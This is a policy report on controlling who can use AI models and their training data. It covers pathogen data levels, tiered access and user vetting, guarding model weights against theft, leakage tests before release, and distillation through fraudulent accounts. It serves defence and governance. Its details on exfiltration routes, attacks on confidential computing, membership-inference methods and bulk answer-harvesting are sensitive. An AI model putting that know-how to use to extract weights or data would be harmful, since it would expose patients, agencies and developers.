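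A single model still has advantages. It can learn from every compartment together, which helps staff who are allowed to see them all. It can also give partial answers, so a hospital clerk might get the date of a patient's appointment but not the diagnosis, even if both come from the same letter. To do this with adapters, the hospital would have to split the letter before training.

Steering also adds little to a model's size or running time. Permit added less than 0.002 percent to the number of weights and made Llama's answers about 4 percent slower. The best method for combining adapters runs the model once for each adapter, so answering an analyst with access to ten compartments would take about ten times as much computation.

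Zhang and colleagues add that adapters take a lot of resources to maintain when permissions change, but this depends on the change. If an analyst joins another compartment, the agency only has to update her permissions, and the system will attach another adapter. If the agency moves files between compartments, it has to retrain every affected adapter. With AAAC, it would need only some new sample questions and averages.

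An owner can use both approaches. Adapters make sense for separating compartments if a leak between them would be serious, such as compartments for covert sources in different countries. Within a compartment, steering could handle finer distinctions among people who are already allowed to see most of the material. But adapters can't restrict access to what the public model learned before the owner added data. If that model can already help someone design a dangerous virus, leaving off an adapter won't remove the ability.

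## Restricting a model for what it can do

A developer can keep a dangerous ability away from most people by leaving out the data that would teach it to a model, or by training the model and limiting who can use it. Biology has detailed proposals for both. In February 2026, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed five levels of restriction for pathogen data. A month earlier, Carter and Butchello (2026) had proposed four risk levels for models in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit.

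In experiments, models trained without data on viruses did worse at tasks involving viruses, but the experiments tested only the kind of data that Bloomfield's team would restrict least. Vetting a model's users can stop most of those who mean harm, but it is likely to turn away many more honest users than malicious ones.

### Five levels of pathogen data

Bloomfield and colleagues sort data into Biosecurity Data Levels by what a model could learn from it. Each level keeps the controls of the level below and adds more. The name imitates the biosafety levels for containing live pathogens in laboratories, but the two systems don't correspond.

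| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who gets access | Main controls added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below | Anyone | Optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Registered users | Access logs, download limits, alerts for unusual activity |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics reach new species, persist or escape detection | Users with an accredited identity | Hardware security keys, watermarks |
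| 3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Users with approval for a particular purpose | A trusted research environment, decoy records |
| 4 | What makes potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural strains | Users who have passed screening in advance | Facial recognition, a record of the data's origins |

A virologist who wanted level 1 data would register, and the provider would log her downloads. Software would flag odd behaviour, such as a burst of downloads in the week before she left her job. For level 3 data she would also have to explain her project and wait for approval. She would then send her code to run where the data is stored, instead of downloading the data. Some records would be fakes that no legitimate project needs, so opening one would set off an alarm.

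Not all of these controls work yet. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that a watermark is hard to preserve once someone edits the data, and that it may be impossible to hide data durably from the people computing with it.

The restrictions would apply only to new data, and an independent Pathogen Data Board would write the detailed rules. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, senior author of the version of the proposal published in *Science*, guessed in *Bioinfohazards*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that about 99 percent of biological data would stay at level 0. Levels 3 and 4 might affect a few dozen laboratories or fewer. Nobody has counted, and little is known about what private companies produce.

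Pannu's team chose to control data because academic biologists routinely share their models and build on each other's, and restricting those models seemed unlikely to work. Functional data is also expensive to produce and requires a laboratory and expert staff, so relatively few places produce it. If those places kept it secure, developers could release other models openly with less worry about what people might later train them to do.

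The controls would achieve little if someone could train a model on level 4 data and then publish the model. Pannu told The Cognitive Revolution that, under the proposal, anyone who trains a model on data from the top two levels should share the model securely or not at all. In the earlier workshop version, Bloomfield and colleagues say that trusted research environments should not let researchers export the weights of models trained on highly hazardous data.

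NIH could relax its similar rule for genomic models if good evidence showed that they don't leak any training data, but a virus model could pass every test for leaks and still be dangerous.

### Whether withholding data removes the ability

EvolutionaryScale removed data about viruses from the training set of the open version of ESM3, a model that designs proteins. It also removed some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins, according to its *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*. The company compared this version with one trained without the filtering, and the filtered version did noticeably worse on tasks involving viruses.

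The evidence from Evo 2, the genome model described earlier, is less clear. Pannu, who helped decide what to exclude from its training data, told The Cognitive Revolution that the model's performance on the affected tasks was "effectively random". But its developers never trained a version that included the excluded viruses, so nobody knows how well it would have performed.

The most careful test so far is *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). The team, which included researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute, trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, some on a full collection of proteins and others on the same collection without the viral ones. The models trained without viral proteins were worse at predicting those proteins but about as good as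 the others at predicting the rest.

The gap grew with the size of the model. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, and the researchers scored how well each ranking agreed with laboratory results, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Between the smallest and the largest model, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 with the full data but only by 0.071 with the filtered data. On other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 with either dataset. The filtered models got 36 percent of the usual benefit of size on viral proteins and 99 percent on the rest. The 36 percent figure could be anywhere from 13 to 60 percent.

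Maiwald and colleagues also found that, in a model with 650 million weights, a narrow filter had more than 60 percent of the effect of a broad one. The narrow filter left out only the proteins of human-infecting viruses (0.11 percent of the data), while the broad one left out all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8 percent). The result is encouraging for a scheme that would leave nearly all data open, although the broad filter's advantage was greater in larger models.

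Further training on the filtered-out data largely restored the lost ability, so filtering is weak protection for a model that anyone can download unless the data is also hard to get.

These results have several limitations. The tests measure how well a model predicts proteins, and no benchmark yet connects such scores to the ability to cause harm. Most of the drop on the mutation test came from one family of viruses, while the scores for some other families barely changed. The team trained each model only once because training is expensive.

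A bigger problem for Biosecurity Data Levels is that all three projects withheld genetic or protein sequences, which belong mostly in level 1. Levels 2 to 4 consist mainly of functional data, and none of the projects tested the effect of withholding it. Bloomfield and colleagues describe their levels as hypotheses that need testing, and testing of the strictest levels has hardly begun.

### Objections to controlling the data

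Controls on data would fail if a model could infer the restricted information from unrestricted data. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the National Academies, the main US scientific advisory body, doubt that anyone can identify in advance a few data points whose removal would block risky predictions but leave related beneficial ones intact. They conclude that the main option is to exclude large amounts of data.

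The experiments by Maiwald and colleagues give this objection some support. Their filtered models still improved on viral proteins as the models got larger, so they must have learned something useful from other proteins, but they improved much less than the unfiltered models. When the team withheld only some families of viruses, the models generally got worse at those families and stayed about as good at the others. Controlling data on a few families could therefore weaken a model's ability with those families but would do little about the rest.

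The National Academies' argument about beneficial predictions is stronger. A model that can't predict how a virus will change is less useful to someone designing a vaccine against it, and no choice of data points seems likely to avoid that. This is a good reason to let approved researchers train on the data instead of keeping it out of every model. Bloomfield and colleagues want to allow this, and accept that they would have to revise their levels if models turned out to generalise well from ordinary data.

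Another objection is that much pathogen data is already public, and nobody can recall it. Yassif, writing for NTI, agrees that trying to remove it would probably be futile and could harm the public health systems that depend on it. But most of the data needed to train future biological models doesn't exist yet, so there is still time to decide who gets it. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Pannu similarly says that legitimate researchers should have the data, but "we shouldn't be posting it anonymously on the internet".

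This reply is much stronger for the higher levels than for level 1. Public databases already contain enormous numbers of viral sequences, so restricting new ones would do little to hinder someone training a model. Large, systematic sets of functional data are rarer, so a new one could add a lot. The case for controls is strongest for functional data, but that is also where there is the least experimental evidence that they would work.

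The third objection is that controls could slow the response to a new disease. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, applies the proposed levels to early 2020. Researchers shared the first genome of the virus openly on 10 January. Within weeks, teams around the world were studying how it enters human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were using such results to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic in March. Under the proposal, much of this work might have fallen under level 3 or 4.

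The proposal already includes an exemption for outbreaks. The version in *Science* recommends expert panels that could lift restrictions during an outbreak, and Bloomfield and colleagues say in the workshop version that policymakers should remove them for any pathogen causing a significant and ongoing outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* supports the exemption but argues that it would probably come too late. In January 2020 nobody knew how far the virus would spread, so a panel, if it had met by then, would have had to decide without that evidence.

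One way around this would be to reverse the default, so that data on a newly discovered pathogen stays open until the panel decides to restrict it. But the panel could not take back anything already published.

The exemption for the virus causing the outbreak would not necessarily cover data on its relatives. Pannu told The Cognitive Revolution that vaccine designers could work so fast in 2020 because earlier research on the original SARS virus had already shown them which protein to target. Vaccine developers would need standing permission to use data on related viruses, granted before any outbreak began.

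NIH committees sometimes take months to decide on requests for human genomic data, and researchers have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary. Bloomfield and colleagues want guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal, which would help with ordinary research. In an outbreak, even a two-week deadline might be too long.

### Four risk levels for models

Carter and Butchello propose managed access for finished models, which means giving only verified users access to a model and checking them more strictly where the risk is higher. The checks depend on what the model can do and on whether users receive its weights or only send it questions.

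| Risk level | Example of a model | Who may download it | Who may use it through a hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | A general model of many kinds of protein or genome, without laboratory tests of its results | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Designs versions of a virus commonly used in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identified, legitimate users |
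| 4 (high) | Trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and checked against new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

Above level 1, hosting a model lowers the required check by one step. An operator that keeps the weights can watch for unusual use, block requests about dangerous pathogens and close accounts. Someone who has downloaded the weights can remove any safeguards built into the model and pass it on. The operator can forbid this in a licence, as Carter and Butchello recommend for levels 3 and 4, but a licence is unlikely to deter someone planning a biological attack.

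Hosting can also widen access. Running a large model takes expensive computers and some technical skill, so a small laboratory may find a hosted model more useful than free weights. Google DeepMind offers both for AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins. Anyone can use a version online, while academics and other noncommercial users can download the weights.

Withholding a model's weights protects little if the developer publishes the code and training data, because a competent user with enough computing power can then train an equivalent model. Biological models are often small, so the computing power is affordable for many of them. A developer that wants to restrict such a model would probably have to restrict its training data as well.

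There is no established method for deciding which level a model belongs to. Carter and Butchello suggest that developers consider how each type of model could be misused. They would raise the level if the model was trained on new experimental data, produces designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many organisms. Ideally biosecurity experts would help, but many academic developers don't have access to any.

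Few developers now restrict a model for what it can do. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, found documented risk assessments for only 2.5 percent of the models in its database and documented safeguards for 3.2 percent. Large language models from the leading companies account for more than half of the models with safeguards. Among the other biological models, 1.4 percent have documented safeguards.

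Academic careers give researchers little reason to restrict the release of their models. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), whose author sits on university promotion committees, says that these committees took years to start giving credit for open-source software and that most would not yet count a restricted release as a contribution. A laboratory that hosts its own model also has to pay for the computers and keep the service running, perhaps long after the grant has ended. Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for shared platforms that would host models for many laboratories.

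### Checking the users

Suppose a virologist named Ama works at a new research institute in Ghana. To download a level 2 model, she would need a working email address or phone number and a connection to an institution with a legitimate interest in such models. For a level 3 model, someone might also call her or check her passport, and look for publications or other signs that she is part of the scientific community. For a level 4 model, she would have to show project plans, perhaps with proof of funding, and the operator might contact a colleague who knew about the project.

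These checks resemble those of companies that make DNA to order. For risky orders, the companies often ask for a signed approval from the customer's biosafety officer, which is stricter than anything Carter and Butchello propose for models. The stricter check makes sense because the customer receives physical material, whereas a model's user receives only a design.

Ama might fail the checks because her institute is unfamiliar and she may have published little, even though she is the kind of person a pandemic model should help. Several of the experts interviewed for the NTI report warned that the usual signs of legitimacy favour rich, established institutions. One wanted a person rather than a program to make the decision, so that a reasonable explanation could make up for a missing credential. Another pointed out that some scientists may not want to identify themselves because they fear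 losing funding or being intimidated over their research interests.

*Know your scientist* proposes a scheme based on banks' anti-money-laundering rules. Research institutions would vouch for their own staff, which is cheaper than having every operator investigate every user. The operator would also screen the model's outputs and monitor each user's behaviour over time. The scheme would help Ama only if the operator already trusted her institute.

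### What vetting can achieve

Even an accurate check makes many mistakes when nearly all the applicants are honest. Suppose that 20,000 people apply to use a model and 10 of them mean harm. The check stops 90 percent of those 10 and wrongly rejects 5 percent of everyone else:

harmful applicants admitted = 10 × 0.10 = 1

honest applicants rejected = 19,990 × 0.05 ≈ 1,000

The check reduces the number of harmful users from ten to one, but it also turns away about 111 honest people for every harmful one it stops. A rejection is therefore very weak evidence against an applicant, and if an operator reported everyone it rejected to the police, almost all of them would be innocent.

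The operator could have staff review the roughly 1,009 rejections. If the reviewers cleared 90 percent of the honest applicants but also approved one of the nine harmful ones, about 100 honest people would remain locked out and two harmful users would have access instead of one. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much damage one user could do. The review is clearly worthwhile for a model that helps with routine laboratory work, but for one that could help start a pandemic, the second harmful user might matter more than the 900 honest ones.

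If a second check were added and its errors were independent of the first one's, the expected number of harmful users would fall from 1 to 0.1, while the number of honest people rejected would nearly double, to about 1,950. In practice the errors would probably overlap. Someone with a real university job and bad intentions is likely to pass checks of their employer, passport and publications, since all three are genuine.

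Strict checks are much easier to justify when few people need the model. If only 300 people had a project that required a level 4 model, the same 5 percent error rate would wrongly exclude about 15 of them, and staff could review each case carefully. This favours the tiered approach of Carter and Butchello, with light checks for widely used models and strict ones for a few specialised models.

If vetting turns away nine of ten harmful applicants, its value still depends on what kind of access the tenth gets. If the model is hosted, the operator may notice what that user is doing and close the account. But if the user has downloaded the weights, they can give copies to the other nine, and the vetting will have achieved almost nothing.

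### Programmes for trusted users

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, plans to use managed access for an AI platform called the Pandemic Preparedness Engine. The platform's AI agents would help with every stage of making a vaccine, from tracking a pathogen to applying for regulatory approval. Carter and Olsen describe stricter verification for users of riskier data and tools in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine*. Carter also co-wrote the NTI framework, so the similarity between the two proposals is not independent support for the framework.

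CEPI wants the same system to protect patient records, human genomes and companies' secrets. This is efficient, but CEPI will need more than a single ranking of users by trust, because a vaccine manufacturer trusted with a powerful design tool may still have no right to see a competitor's data. The legal agreements CEPI plans to sign with its main users could specify what each may see.

CEPI also plans to leave data with its owners where possible and to have an automated agent monitor the platform for signs of misuse. But Carter and Olsen say technical development is only beginning, so there are no results yet. Fair access is one of the unsolved problems. Participants at a workshop that CEPI and WHO's Africa office held in Nairobi in March 2026 said that decisions about whom to trust should consider local circumstances, and that the bodies overseeing those decisions should be representative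 and transparent.

AI companies already restrict some general-purpose models in this way. Anthropic at first withheld Claude Mythos Preview, which is very good at finding security flaws in software, from the general public. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the model to about 50 partners in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic said that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. It later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the programme.

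Anthropic now offers a restricted version of a model alongside a public one. In November 2026 it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

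This arrangement avoids the main drawback of leaving out data, because approved researchers get a model with all its abilities. But the public version has learned the same things, so its safety depends on the safeguards and on Anthropic keeping control of the weights. A model that never learned the ability would be safer if a user got past the safeguards, but less useful to the researchers.

OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense programme, as Trump and colleagues described it in July 2026, gives trusted developers and government partners access to advanced life-science models for work on biodefence, public health and pandemic preparedness. Within government, only authorised people can use the models, and only for defined tasks, and experts review the work. OpenAI has promised to publish its general findings and methods when it can do so safely.

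Restricting a model for a short time makes more sense in cybersecurity than in biology. A company that learns of a flaw in its software can often fix it within weeks, after which the model's ability to find it matters much less. Developing a vaccine or a diagnostic test takes longer, and some biological dangers may have no fix. Trump and colleagues therefore argue that early access to a biological model should end when defenders have finished a specific task, such as updating the software that screens DNA orders, rather than after a fixed number of days.

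Trump and colleagues also doubt that Glasswing's way of choosing users would suit biology. Its partners were organisations with large security teams and close ties to Anthropic, whereas biological expertise is scattered across hospitals, universities and public health laboratories. Trump and colleagues would choose people for their role and competence rather than their institution's prestige, starting with those who can reduce the risk in practice. The list includes diagnostic laboratories, biosafety officers, teams that screen DNA orders, and scientists in the regions likely to suffer most from an outbreak.

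## Preventing the model from being copied

Vetting the users of a restricted model achieves little if other people can get a copy. A thief may take the weights, or an operator may release them without realising what they reveal. Someone without the weights can still copy much of what the model does by training another model on its answers. Staff can do this by accident if they save answers in a place where they are later used to train a general-purpose model.

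### Limiting outgoing data

Models are large files, so an operator can slow a thief down by limiting how much data leaves the computers that hold them. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. With a limit of one gigabyte a day:

time to copy the model = 140 gigabytes ÷ 1 gigabyte a day = 140 days

The limit only delays the theft, so someone has to watch the traffic during those 140 days. Ordinary use should stay far below the limit. A 300-word answer takes up about 2 kilobytes, so 10,000 answers a day total only 20 megabytes. If outgoing data stays close to a gigabyte day after day, something is wrong.

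The operator should limit outgoing data based on the size of the smallest useful copy of the model. Developers often shrink models by storing each weight in half a byte, usually with a modest loss of quality. A model with 70 billion weights then takes up 35 gigabytes, which someone could copy out in 35 days at 1 gigabyte a day. The limit must also apply to the total data sent by all routes, including backups and engineers' maintenance connections.

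Adapters are much harder to protect this way. An adapter a thousandth of the size of this model takes up 140 megabytes, and a thief could copy it out in about three and a half hours. If the agency attached it to a public model, the thief needs nothing else, because the adapter contains everything the model learned from the agency's secret reports and anyone can download the rest.

If a thief could use all of a 20-megabyte daily limit, which is just enough for 10,000 answers, they could copy the adapter out in a week. To stretch that to 140 days, the operator would have to cut the limit to one megabyte a day, enough for only about 500 answers. The agency therefore needs to control access to the file itself. It can encrypt the adapter, let only the software that runs the model decrypt it, and require two people to approve any copy. It should also log every access to the file, since an unexplained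 entry may be the only sign of a theft.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for the US research organisation RAND, describes 38 kinds of attack that could be used to steal weights. It defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a system could probably withstand.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
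| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's hackers, on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

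An agency that trains a model on its secret reports should expect attackers from the last two rows, because foreign intelligence services already want those reports. A hospital may need only level 3. RAND's team thought that companies could not reach level 5 in 2024 and would need help from national security agencies to get there.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) announced stronger protection for its model weights. It described more than 100 security controls, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. The controls are meant to stop criminal groups and other attackers without state backing. This target is close to RAND's level 3 but excludes sophisticated insiders. An agency would have to include them, because a restricted model with few users is more at risk from the agency's staff than from outsiders.

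### Isolated networks and confidential computing

An air-gapped network has no connection to the internet, so nobody can copy a model from it remotely. Staff still have to bring in software updates and take out results, usually on a disc or drive, or through a device that lets data pass in only one direction.

The main weakness of an air gap is the people with access to the isolated network. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of reports from a classified network separate from the public internet, partly onto rewritable CDs. The 140-gigabyte model would fill 200 CDs and the adapter a fifth of one, but a cheap memory stick can now hold either. Operators of isolated networks therefore need to disable ports, control removable drives and record what staff copy to them.

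Confidential computing is designed for owners who want to run a model on a cloud company's computers, where an air gap is impractical. The processor encrypts the memory it uses, so the cloud company's administrators can't read the weights while the model is running. The processor also produces a signed statement of which software it has loaded, and the owner checks that it is the approved version before sending the key that unlocks the weights.

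*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found that confidential computing slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7 percent, and the largest models hardly at all. For universities, the equipment is a bigger obstacle than the loss of speed. Bloomfield and colleagues note that few academic researchers can get the specialised hardware that confidential computing requires, and that fitting it into existing systems adds cost.

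The protection can also fail if an attacker has physical access to the machine. *TEE.fail* (2025) showed that equipment costing less than $1,000 can read signals between a server's processor and its memory. The attack recovered the secret keys that Intel processors use to sign their statements, which could let an attacker make an unprotected machine look like a secure one. On AMD processors, it recovered keys from software running inside the protected machine. Confidential computing is still useful against a remote hacker or a curious administrator, but it is much weaker against a dishonest cloud company or a state that can get into the data centre. It also doesn't stop copies that the approved software is allowed to send out.

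### The Five Safes

Outside researchers often train models on health records in trusted research environments, as the Foresight team did. Most of these environments follow a set of rules called the Five Safes, which statisticians developed for data on people and businesses. Training a model complicates each of these rules.

| Rule | What the environment's staff do | The complication with a model |
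|---|---|---|
| Safe people | Approve and train each researcher | Someone who borrows an account may get the model too |
| Safe projects | Check that the data owner has approved the purpose | The model may be able to do things outside that purpose |
| Safe data | Remove names and supply only the fields needed | The weights may store details from those fields |
| Safe settings | Provide locked-down computers | Training needs powerful processors and outside software |
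| Safe outputs | Check all results before they leave | Nobody can check weights by reading them |

UK LLC (2025), which runs an environment for long-term population studies, points out a problem with approving research by project: a modern medical model can predict a vast range of outcomes, including ones the researchers never asked to study. UK LLC requires researchers to keep the model within the approved project and audits their work to check that they do.

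UK Biobank, which holds health data on 500,000 volunteers, moved most researchers onto its own platform in 2024 and restricted downloads of participants' records, but nobody screened the files that researchers took out. In April 2026 it found three listings on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace, that appeared to offer its data for sale. One described records on all 500,000 participants. UK Biobank (2026) blames people at or connected with Chinese hospitals that had taken part in approved projects. In two of the cases, the lead researcher said that an unregistered colleague had used a registered researcher's account.

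UK Biobank learned of the listings from an anonymous email, not from its own monitoring. It believes nobody bought the data, but it relied heavily on the institutions' own accounts and could verify little of them. It closed the platform and said in June that it would stay closed until there was a check on outgoing files. Staff would probably check files by hand at first, with an automated system due in early 2027.

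The people involved took tables of data, but without a check on outputs they could have taken a trained model just as easily. Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website* reports that UK Biobank also planned a strict limit on the size of exported files and daily monitoring of exports. A size limit would make it harder to take the whole database but would do little to stop someone taking a small model or one sensitive fact about every participant. At one bit per person, a list of which participants have a particular disease takes only 63 kilobytes.

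### Deciding whether a model may leave

Trusted research environments disagree about whether trained models should ever leave. UK LLC lets researchers bring models in but doesn't let them take any out "under any circumstances". This avoids difficult judgements about leakage, but it also prevents hospitals elsewhere from using the models and other scientists from testing them on their own data. The Eastern England Secure Data Environment allows release after a review (*Eastern England SDE Researcher Model Disclosure Control SOP*, 2026). The researcher documents the model's purpose and training, and staff then release it, ask for changes or refuse.

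Suppose a researcher wants to take out a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within a month, trained on 10,000 records. The reviewer can start with rules that environments already use for ordinary statistics. Preen and Smith (2025), in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, show how three of them apply to models:

| Rule | Example |
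|---|---|
| The number of records must exceed the number of trainable weights by at least 10 | A formula with 21 weights needs at least 31 patients |
| No result may describe fewer than *k* people | If *k* is 10, no final branch of a decision tree may contain only three patients |
| The model may not give any patient a probability below *k* ÷ (number of records) for any outcome | If *k* is 10, the lowest probability allowed is 0.1 percent |

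The last rule catches models whose predictions are too certain. If a model predicts a 100% chance of readmission for a particular kind of patient, it has probably revealed that every such patient in the data was readmitted.

Applied strictly, the first rule would exclude most neural networks. An adapter with 550,000 weights would need 550,010 records, about 20 times the number of discharge summaries from the German hospital. A reviewer who wants to release any language model will have to rely on other evidence.

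The next step is to attack the model and see what it reveals about its training data. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes SACRO-ML, a free set of tools for this. One part warns researchers about risky settings before they train the model, and detects if someone later changes a setting to a safer value without retraining. The other part runs simulated attacks on the finished model and writes a report for the reviewer.

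One of the attacks is a membership test, which compares the model with many imitations, called shadow models, trained on different samples of the data. Preen and Smith used 100 shadow models for each attack and repeated the attack ten times for each combination of settings. Since this takes a lot of computing, they recommend first using checks that need less to rule out the worst models. They found that the settings that were riskiest on one dataset were generally the riskiest on others too. More accurate models were no more likely to leak, so researchers can often choose safer settings without losing accuracy.

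A reviewer shouldn't rely on the average result of a membership test. If the test identifies 20 of the 10,000 patients with certainty and is no better than chance on the rest, its overall score is 0.002 × 1 + 0.998 × 0.5 = 0.501. That looks like guessing, yet 20 people have lost their privacy. Preen and Smith therefore also measure the test's accuracy on the records where it is most confident.

Another attack tries to fill in a missing fact. The software takes a patient's record, removes one value, such as smoking status, and tries every possible value to see which makes the model most confident. It does this for patients in the training data and for others who were not, and compares the results:

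attribute risk ratio = share of training records completed correctly ÷ share of other records completed correctly

If the attack succeeds for 12 percent of the training patients and 8 percent of other patients, the ratio is 1.5. Smith and colleagues count any ratio above 1 as a leak. If the attack succeeded for 12 percent of both groups, the ratio would be 1, because the model would have learned only a general pattern, such as a link between smoking and lung disease.

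SACRO-ML also includes worst-case attacks, which assume that the attacker knows more than a real one probably would. This is sensible because the environment can't take back a released model when somebody invents a better attack. There is no universal pass mark, so the staff of each environment set their own limits, such as the minimum number of patients in each final branch of a decision tree. Software usually sets this minimum to one by default, which would fail the rule on small groups.

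Preen and Smith stress that such checks can show that a model is unsafe but can't certify that it is safe. Their low-compute checks are usually right when they flag a model, but they miss some vulnerable ones. The September 2026 version of SACRO-ML describes its attacks as tests of classification models, which sort cases into categories, so a reviewer who receives a fine-tuned language model would need to add tests of whether it recites or paraphrases its training data.

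Few people are qualified to check models for leaks, which *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* calls a specialist activity. In workshops described in Dementias Platform UK's *AI Risk Report DARE UK*, data owners said they lacked the expertise to assess AI projects comfortably and relied on the research environment's staff for guidance. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting projects by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak would do. Experts could then focus on, for example, a model trained on psychiatric notes, while less specialised staff check a simple model of waiting times.

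A model that fails the review can stay in the environment, where users can still query it. A hazardous virus model should stay there even if it passes. For such models, Bloomfield and colleagues would extend the output checks to cover dangerous sequences and laboratory instructions.

A mistaken release may never be discovered, because nobody has to report an attack on a model that they run on their own computer. The environment can keep a copy of each model it releases and test it again as attacks improve, which would at least let it warn patients. It can do little to control a model once it is released. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways of controlling AI models in use and found none adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

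### Imitating a model through its answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. Companies do this legitimately to make cheaper versions of their own models. A rival can also distill any model it can query, and securing the weights doesn't prevent this.

Leading AI companies say this happens on a large scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a busy customer. Anthropic says it connected the accounts through signs such as shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Also in February 2026, Google reported that someone had sent Gemini more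 than 100,000 prompts designed to make it reveal its full reasoning.

These companies have a commercial interest in portraying their rivals as copyists. The companies can count the questions they receive, but they can't see how a rival used the answers or how much its model improved. Their reports are good evidence that people try to collect answers in bulk, but weaker evidence of how well the resulting copies work.

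A specialist model with few users is easier to protect from someone collecting its answers to train a copy. Suppose an agency has 200 analysts who each ask its model 20 questions a working day. Nobody can open thousands of fake accounts, because the agency checks every user in person. At the normal rate, one analyst would need 5,000 working days, or about 20 years, to collect 100,000 answers, and anyone who tried to do it in a month would stand out.

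But a thief may need far fewer answers to copy a narrow skill than to improve a general-purpose model. Someone could probably imitate the hospital's letter-sorting model with a few thousand letters and the department it chose for each. An operator can make this harder by limiting the number of questions and giving only the chosen department, rather than a probability for all ten. The operator can also look for users who work systematically through a subject instead of asking about their own cases.

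What a thief gains by distilling a model depends on why the owner restricted it. A student model can learn a secret only if the teacher's answers contain or imply it, so a teacher that leaks little will pass on few secrets. But useful answers are what a student needs to learn a dangerous ability. Distillation is therefore a greater worry for the virus model than for one that drafts patients' letters.

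An owner who suspects that another model is a copy can look for unusual mistakes or phrases that the two share. Random codes planted in the training data are better evidence that someone stole the weights. An unrelated model has a one-in-a-million chance of ranking the planted six-digit code above all other six-digit codes. A model distilled from the original usually will not learn the code, unless the original happened to output it. Bloomfield and colleagues add that a watermark should be difficult for anyone else to plant, because a thief could otherwise use it to frame an innocent laboratory.

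### Answers that become training data

A restricted model's answers can also end up in a general-purpose model without anyone intending to copy it. Suppose the personnel department at Bob's company uses its restricted model to draft a memo about pay, and someone saves the memo in a folder that all staff can read. The company later fine-tunes a model for everyone on the files in that folder. The all-documents rule would allow this, because every user may open every file. Bob can then learn about the pay policy from a model that was never trained on the original documents.

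The same thing can happen outside the company if an employee pastes an answer into a public chatbot whose provider trains on conversations. Logs are an even richer source of training data. The agency's 200 analysts produce 4,000 answers a day, so its log would contain 100,000 after 25 working days. A contractor who received the log to improve another product would have a ready-made training set.

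The simplest protection is to give each answer the same access list as the model that produced it, and to have the software attach that list when someone saves the answer. Staff could ask for a wider list after checking that the text contains nothing restricted. Contracts with suppliers should prohibit training on questions and answers, and whoever assembles data for a general model should leave out files that came from restricted ones. To check whether this works, the company can put a random code in the log, where no legitimate training program should read it, and test each new general model for that code.

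An operator could delete every question and answer at the end of each session, but then nobody could check later whether an approved user had misused the model. If the operator needs a log for that purpose, it has to guard the log as carefully as the model's weights.

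## Overseeing a model that outsiders cannot inspect

Restricting a model leaves fewer people able to misuse it, but also fewer who might notice misuse or faults. Suppose a model makes a particular dangerous mistake once in 100,000 questions. If a public service answers a million questions a day, about ten users a day will see the mistake, and some of them will probably complain or publish it. An agency whose 200 analysts ask a total of 4,000 questions a day will see it about once every 25 working days. The analyst who gets the wrong answer may not recognise it, and can't ask anyone outside the agency about it.

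Restriction does make individual users easier to trace. Nobody keeps a record when someone misuses an open model on their own computer, whereas the agency knows who its users are and can log everything they ask. If an analyst looks up her former husband, her managers can find the question in the log. But the log is a poor check on the people who run the agency, because they would control the record of their own misuse, such as spying on journalists.

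### How insiders could misuse a model

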